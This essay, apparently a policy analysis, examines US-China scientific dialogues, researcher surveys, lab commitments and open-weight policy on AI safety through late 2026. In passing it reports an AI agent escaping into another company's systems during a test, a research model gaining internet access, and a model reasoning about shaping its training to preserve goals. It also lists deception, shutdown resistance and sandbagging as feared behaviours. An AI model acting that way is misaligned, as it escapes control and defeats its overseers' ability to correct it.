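| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | AI crosses verifiable global red lines | Developers' tests and an international body |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | A developer widely releases a dangerous model before testing it | Evaluators in each leading AI country |

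The demands became more practical but also narrower. After the Venice meeting, Futurism complained that the scientists were relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. The London text is more specific. It discusses hospitals, power grids and DNA orders, and a government official could begin work on several of its recommendations immediately.

However, the London signatories left out the red lines, the international audit and the spending target. They mentioned loss of control only briefly near the end, as one of the risks ahead. A company could do everything they asked and still train a far more powerful model if it tested the model and delayed the release where necessary, whereas the Beijing proposals might have required it to stop.

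The London scientists' description of current models suggests that the Beijing lines had already been crossed. In 2024 they had said that no system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. It is not certain that the line was crossed, because a human may still have been directing those operations, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether it had been.

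The scientists probably also narrowed their demands to make them easier for governments to accept. Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and criminal hackers, and can oppose them without giving up anything of their own. China's 2016 draft of a biosecurity code also focused on non-state actors. But a rival's army and intelligence services may use the same models, and the London recommendations do not address what states might do to each other.

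Even the central sentence differs between the two languages. In English, the scientists ask states to recognize the common threat and "commit to prevention efforts", which each state could do alone. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks states to commit to working together on prevention. Elsewhere, the English text calls for coordination, especially between the United States and China, so the translators may just have made the intention explicit.

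### Agreeing on what to study and on what to stop

Scientists find it much easier to agree on research. In April 2025, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore to set priorities for technical work on keeping general-purpose AI under control, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus. A revised version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes research on assessing the risk of losing control of a system and on secure facilities for testing models.

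The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers consider the same technical problems important, but it does not show that they would support the same limits on AI. Researchers can want better tests whether they expect AI to destroy humanity or think it quite safe. Companies can use the results, and nobody has to give up a project.

The International AI Safety Report goes further by trying to establish what is known about the risks. Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support it, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the work (UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023)). For the February 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content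 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). Chinese scientists have held senior advisory roles, and a Concordia AI staff member helped write the first edition.

Governments have not always paid attention to the report. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organizers of the February 2025 summit in Paris relegated discussion of it to a back room. But the report has given people in different countries a common way to classify the risks, as misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) reports from a private discussion among experts that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. This may be the clearest case of the scientists' work entering official use, although a government can adopt a classification without restricting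 anything.

The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as one of its chairs. In July 2026 the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. Scientists who want every government to trust their findings have the same good reason to avoid asking any government to stop its work on AI.

The clearest demand to stop came from outside the Dialogues. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development could proceed safely and controllably. More than 130,000 people had signed by February 2026, including Bengio and Hinton. Yao and Zhang were among the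 Chinese signatories.

The call would restrict laboratories much more than the London recommendations, because it concerns building a system and they mostly concern releasing one. It is also much less detailed, and does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how one country could tell whether another was training a forbidden system. Bengio, Yao and Zhang all signed a text in London six months later that did not repeat the demand. They may have thought that a ban was right but that governments would not agree to it, or other participants may have opposed it.

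### Who signed

Some of the best-known signatories, including Yao (born in 1946) and Hinton (born in 1947), are near the end of their careers. Yao, Hinton and Bengio have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Their understanding of the technology is hard to question, and they have little to fear professionally from speaking out, but they do not run the teams that train the largest models.

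Some people from those companies have signed too, though an employee's signature does not commit the company. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance as signatories in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba is on any of the first four lists of signatories.

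Tang probably has more to lose than most signatories, because his company, now called Z.ai, builds some of China's most capable open-weight models. He also signed a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose *Individual Signatories* lists him as Z.ai's founder. If governments enforced red lines, he would have to apply them to his own products. Yao's influence on companies is less direct but probably wider. The founders of many leading Chinese technology firms took his course at Tsinghua, according to Portside's *Sunday Science*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

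The Dialogues have therefore come closer to the people doing the potentially dangerous work than the Pugwash biologists came to the staff of Biopreparat. But not all the Western signatories are based in the United States. Bengio and Hinton both live in Canada, and several other signatories work in Britain or Singapore. The group briefed senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but IDAIS describes no comparable session with officials in Washington.

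### China's AI safety association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the Chinese signatories also helped to create an AI safety institute at home. At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models, and a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, raised the subject at a Beijing conference, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. Competing groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the official body.

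The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at an event during the Paris summit. It is a network of existing universities and institutes rather than a new agency, so the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, although some of its members do. So far it has mainly represented China in discussions abroad.

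Yao, its most famous scientist, has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads the institute that co-hosted the launch. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, promoted a Chinese safety network in 2024. He sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has also signed several IDAIS statements, seems closely connected to the association, though its website does not list her.

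These people have access to officials that most Western signatories lack, and some of their ideas may have reached the leadership that way. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms calling for AI to remain always under human control. Xi used nearly the same words at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, and also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that fears superintelligence, collected the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had little reason to include contrary evidence. The wording about human control is also general enough that officials could have arrived at it without Xue, and a ruling party that wants to control information has its own reasons to insist on control of AI.

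The same closeness probably limits what the scientists can ask for. They can express alarm in public, as Yao did at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai when he said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But Chinese leaders have put economic growth through AI first, and Singer and colleagues think the leaders supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. By mid-2025 the association had not brought about rigorous safety tests of Chinese frontier models.

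Yevgeny Velikhov's influence in the 1980s depended on Gorbachev's backing in much the same way. The Chinese scientists' influence will be easier to judge if they ever publicly press for a rule that would slow a Chinese company. Pressing to delay open-weight releases, as the London text recommends, would be a good test, because Chinese companies rely heavily on such releases to win users abroad.

### The official talks of 2026

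American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, then held no more for over two years. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. During a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump agreed with Xi to open a new official dialogue on AI.

China's commerce ministry told reporters that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to continue discussing AI's risks and benefits in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

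*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The governments had not announced who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one.

An incident channel is close to what the scientists had wanted in Venice. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has signed several of the statements, asked at the time, "who are you going to call?" if a model began to improve itself. The resemblance suggests that the scientists may have influenced the governments, but hotlines have been standard between nuclear powers since the 1960s, and officials hardly needed AI scientists to propose one. The two governments' public announcements do not include the scientists' more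 distinctive ideas, such as verifiable red lines or mutual checks on training runs.

Events may have influenced officials more than the statements did. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that an open-source model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre that Fu leads. An incident like this would give both governments a practical reason to want a direct line to each other.

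Xiao suggests that the talks begin with misuse by non-state actors, the danger the London meeting had concentrated on. She says that experts in IDAIS and other private dialogues are already discussing many of the technical questions, so the main obstacles are political. She also warns that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some fear joining such discussions will make future travel harder. Putting the official dialogue inside trade negotiations could also leave the scientists out, since the officials in charge are mostly experts on tariffs and finance.

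Outside these talks, the two governments spent the summer of 2026 building separate groups of partners. In late June, Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring economic growth through AI. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some experts thought the new organization was mostly for show, and several feared that the two initiatives would divide AI governance into rival camps.

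Between the two summits, all 193 UN members were invited to a dialogue in Geneva. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Officials on both sides mention safety in their speeches, but the governments are putting more visible effort into winning partners.

### The sceptics and the organizers' reply

Sceptics point out that the statements don't oblige signatories to do anything. IDAIS has no members or inspectors, and a company whose chief scientist signs can release a new model the next day. Governments also benefit from the meetings whether or not they change policy. After the 2025 statement, Yao told Yicai Global that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). This was useful to the Chinese government,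 which had just proposed basing its new organization in the city.

Another objection is that "safety" means different things in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that companies must file a chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it, and that the regulator's standards cover political content. Under these standards, a question about preserving Uyghur culture can count as a threat to national unity. A Chinese company could therefore promise to make its models safe and keep the promise largely by censoring them.

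This objection applies more to vague promises than to the Dialogues. Whether a model can copy itself without human help does not depend on a government's views about Uyghur culture. The signatories' more specific demands are valuable partly because officials cannot easily reinterpret them. Some Chinese institutes also test models for dangers that Western evaluators would recognize, such as advice on making chemical weapons.

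The organizers reply that scientists have to agree before governments can, and that private contact makes agreement possible. In Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" there. Gardels argues that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology can counter the companies and security officials driving it forward. His magazine belongs to the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and some signatories are not disinterested, because they run or work for AI companies. The Safe AI Forum, however, refuses money from corporate AI laboratories.

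*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the organizers some support by stating that the Oxford and Beijing texts informed later official negotiations. This statement does not meet Haas's test for influence, and the briefing papers and officials' notes that might meet it are not public.

The Chinese safety association is the strongest evidence in the organizers' favor. Its founders took the idea from institutes they had seen abroad, argued for it at home and gained government support within about fifteen months. Singer and colleagues see this as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. In this case, however, the idea of having such an institute spread without the British and American practice of testing frontier models.

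## Whether AI researchers and laboratories agree on what to hold back

Dozens of prominent scientists have signed joint statements on AI risk, but most of the many thousands of people who work on the models have not. A norm that the engineers do not share is unlikely to survive commercial pressure. Three large surveys give some idea of what AI researchers think. All three are out of date, since the latest closed in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's model rivalled American systems.

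| Fieldwork | Replies | Response rate | Researchers in or from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | Some results by country of first degree; very few respondents worked in China |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Grouped with the rest of Asia |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | About 8% worked in China; no separate results |

### What researchers feared

The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has the most direct question about extreme risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at six leading venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent among researchers with first degrees from Asia and 5 per cent among those with first degrees from North America and Europe.

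Researchers educated in Asia were therefore, if anything, more worried, which counts against the idea that fear of AI is peculiar to the West. But the difference is small and depends on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, both the Asian and the North American groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5 per cent, and the Asian group was more hopeful about extremely good ones. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many people with Asian degrees work in the United States.

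Respondents to the same survey also chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster progress. There was no majority for slowing down, even though respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally and so did not have to worry about a rival pulling ahead. The published results do not divide these answers by region.

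For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up far more often. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Only 0.2 per cent named geopolitics. These results are compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

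### What they would publish

The 2019 survey reported by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is old but has the best questions about publication. In it, 59 per cent of respondents supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. Most also believed in sharing research, but while 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model.

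Five years later, most of the respondents to O'Donovan's survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The two results are compatible, because a person can favour openness in general and still accept exceptions. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", so some respondents may have been thinking of code rather than the model itself.

The 2019 survey gives a little evidence about trust between the two countries. Respondents with first degrees from China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than respondents with American degrees did, and they saw less difference between the two. Thirty-one per cent of respondents also said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, though this is easier to say than to do. Zhang and colleagues had too few respondents working in China to report their views of the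 Chinese military.

Pollsters have hardly surveyed researchers in China. The 2024 survey was available only in English. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Only 17 of the 211 who gave a region were in Asia, and nine participants worked for frontier AI companies. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. The respondents were students rather than AI researchers, though some may now work at Chinese laboratories.

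Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that Chinese researchers ignore the subject. It points to Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head large state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai and are among the most outspoken Chinese scientists on safety. But the opinions of two directors are weak evidence of what their staff think.

### The divide between companies and universities

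Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research themselves (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of the red lines in the 2024 Beijing statement covered almost the same risk.

The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One objection was that a precise line, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Another was that a line could block useful work if drawn too early and would achieve nothing if drawn too late. An employee of a leading company thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost all the interviewees preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far a company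 had automated its research.

Researchers were divided on how fast AI might advance, mainly between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their managers encouraged them to discuss the risks. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university could seem "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in believing that those models will soon be very powerful.

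These interviews are weak evidence about China. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and their definition of a frontier company covered only five American firms. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself faster and faster. One, a professor from China, said that people on Weibo thought it was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". These second-hand impressions do not show what the companies' own researchers believe.

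Knowledge of the subject may matter more than nationality. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little. That gap was almost as large as the one between Asia and the West. Studying the risks may cause the worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

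### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one Chinese company, Z.ai. Each promised to decide for itself what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks along these lines. They list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards as a model approaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* named a "critical" level at which the company would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But it allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

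In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause is better evidence of restraint than a written promise, because pausing costs money. But it lasted less than two weeks and followed a specific accident, so it does not show that OpenAI would pause for a year while its competitors carried on.

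The main Chinese commitments do not specify when a company must hold back a model, so a company could keep them all and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. Seventeen companies made these commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models, protect data and explain what the models can and cannot do. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that the second International AI Safety Report drew attention to these voluntary promises.

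A stricter Chinese text, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework is much closer to the American ones than the 17 companies' promises are. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute, and DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to follow its rules.

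| Promise | Point at which work would stop | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, but each company sets its own | Left to each company |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes, at the "critical" level, with an exception for rivals' behaviour | Reports on the company's own models |
| 17 Chinese companies, 2024 | No | No common set of tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yes, at a red line | Tests of several companies' models |

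Practice varies more than the texts compared in the table. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how developers release advanced models, found significant differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions.

Governments have done little to make such promises binding. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. That same month, a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so an American company can lose business for this kind of restraint.

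China's main standards body for AI safety published a new governance framework in September 2026. According to MIRI, the framework warns of AI that improves itself, deceives people, resists being shut down or deliberately does badly in tests. American laboratories worry about much the same dangers. Officials and engineers in both countries can now describe the problem in similar terms, but they still have no common rule on when to stop.

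### Why many Chinese laboratories give their models away

Chinese and American laboratories differ most clearly over open weights. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while most leading American companies keep theirs secret and sell access to the models.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each find that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The American laboratory can release its model behind filters, watch for suspicious users, close their accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The Chinese laboratory loses these options once it publishes the model's weights, and other people can then remove its built-in safeguards. It can prevent misuse only before release, so the same test result should make it more cautious. The scientists who met in London had asked open-weight developers to take precautions of this kind.

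Commercial reasons explain most of the Chinese preference for openness. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that free releases bring young companies investors, talented staff and publicity. American chip controls also make it hard for these companies to serve many customers while training the next model, so it helps them if users run the model on their own machines. Alibaba can hope that people who like its models will buy its cloud services.

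American companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Field's interviewees expected companies to withhold models that could speed up AI research, mainly to protect their lead over competitors. This reason came up in 12 of the 25 interviews. Scarce computing power, which companies might prefer to use for their own research, came up in ten, and security or the spread of dangerous abilities in six. A shortage of chips therefore gives American companies a reason to withhold models, even though it gives Chinese companies a reason to publish them.

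A closed model is not necessarily an example of restraint, because a company can withhold it from the public and still use it in research to build a stronger one. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use.

Opinions also differ within each country. In the American interviews, researchers contrasted Meta's tradition of openness with OpenAI's secrecy. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's research team favoured open releases because of what they could build with them, while its marketing team wanted a closed model for its higher revenue. ByteDance publishes some models but keeps its main image and video generators closed. Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed, then announced in July 2026 that the next version would be open.

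Tang Jie, the Z.ai founder who has signed statements calling for red lines, wrote in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", because using both would help it grow and protect national security. This position would allow a lab to keep a dangerous model private, but because the reason he gave was national security, it might also allow the release of a model that endangered mainly foreigners.

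### Beijing's new controls

The Chinese government has not settled the question. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models much, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks they would be more likely to act if the models became a serious hacking threat to China. An American and British government assessment in July 2026 judged that recent leading Chinese models were significantly behind in hacking ability, which may help explain why Beijing had not yet intervened.

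That month officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet.

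The most detailed description of the draft is in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's core data and of AI agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. It also uses numerical thresholds, including more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's ten best.

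These thresholds resemble the ones in safety frameworks, but their purpose would be to identify technology that China might not want to lose. A company that wanted to publish its weights would usually get an automatic licence, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with open releases. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was still allowing open releases but was showing that it could stop them. If it did, foreigners would lose access to the models, but Chinese companies could continue to develop them.

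### What foreigners can check

Open weights do help restraint in one way, by letting rivals examine the model. In October 2026 the British safety laboratory Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, about a model from Z.ai. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

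Foreign researchers found a worrying behavior in a leading Chinese model and could publish their finding without a ministry's permission, whereas Matthew Meselson had to wait thirteen years to investigate in Sverdlovsk. The Chinese commentary on the export controls makes a similar argument for openness. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one costs much less, so many institutes and governments can look for dangers if they have the model's weights.

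Outsiders have less freedom to test closed American models, because the developers decide how much outsiders can see. The US government's testing centre has agreements with five American developers, but a Chinese institute is unlikely to get similar access. It has to test the version the developer sells, if it can get that.

Checking an open model also has limits. Apollo could study only what Z.ai had released, so it would have learned nothing about any stronger model the company had in its own laboratory. And because the model has already been released, the test comes too late to stop it from spreading. A closed model is easier to restrain but harder for a rival to verify, so the two countries' laboratories have opposite weaknesses.

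### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. This does not require the strong model's weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

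Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Each side can therefore believe it is in the right, and Chinese companies probably cannot examine the customer records that would support the accusation.

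The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Without knowing which is true, it is hard to judge how much an American company would lose by withholding a dangerous model. If the official is right, its Chinese rivals would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Otherwise, they would largely catch up anyway, and the company would lose its lead.

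Fear of copying makes checking harder. One of Field's interviewees expected companies to keep their strongest models private partly because a release "risks distillation". A company that hides a model's reasoning from competitors also hides it from foreign safety researchers, who need to read it to do work like Apollo's. Chinese officials fear theft too, and their July meeting with the companies also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

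### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers' fears differ less between countries than the conditions under which their companies work. The one large survey with regional figures found the Asian group slightly more worried. Whether a company releases open weights depends mostly on its access to chips, its need for customers and its position in the market, and companies in the same country make different choices. Governments widen the differences between countries through chip controls, export rules and accusations of theft. If chips became plentiful in China, or a Chinese company took the lead, some Chinese laboratories would probably start to behave more like American ones.

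Fear of extreme risks does not reliably predict who favours restraint either. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely both to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Most of Field's interviewees thought automating AI research was among the gravest dangers, but they disagreed about red lines, and several worked for companies that were trying to automate such research.

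Many researchers in both countries therefore seem to have the same fear but have not agreed on a policy. Firms disagree most about what to release, and few have said clearly what they would refuse to build. A better survey would ask staff at the leading laboratories in both countries which test result would make them stop work, and whether they would still stop if a rival did not.
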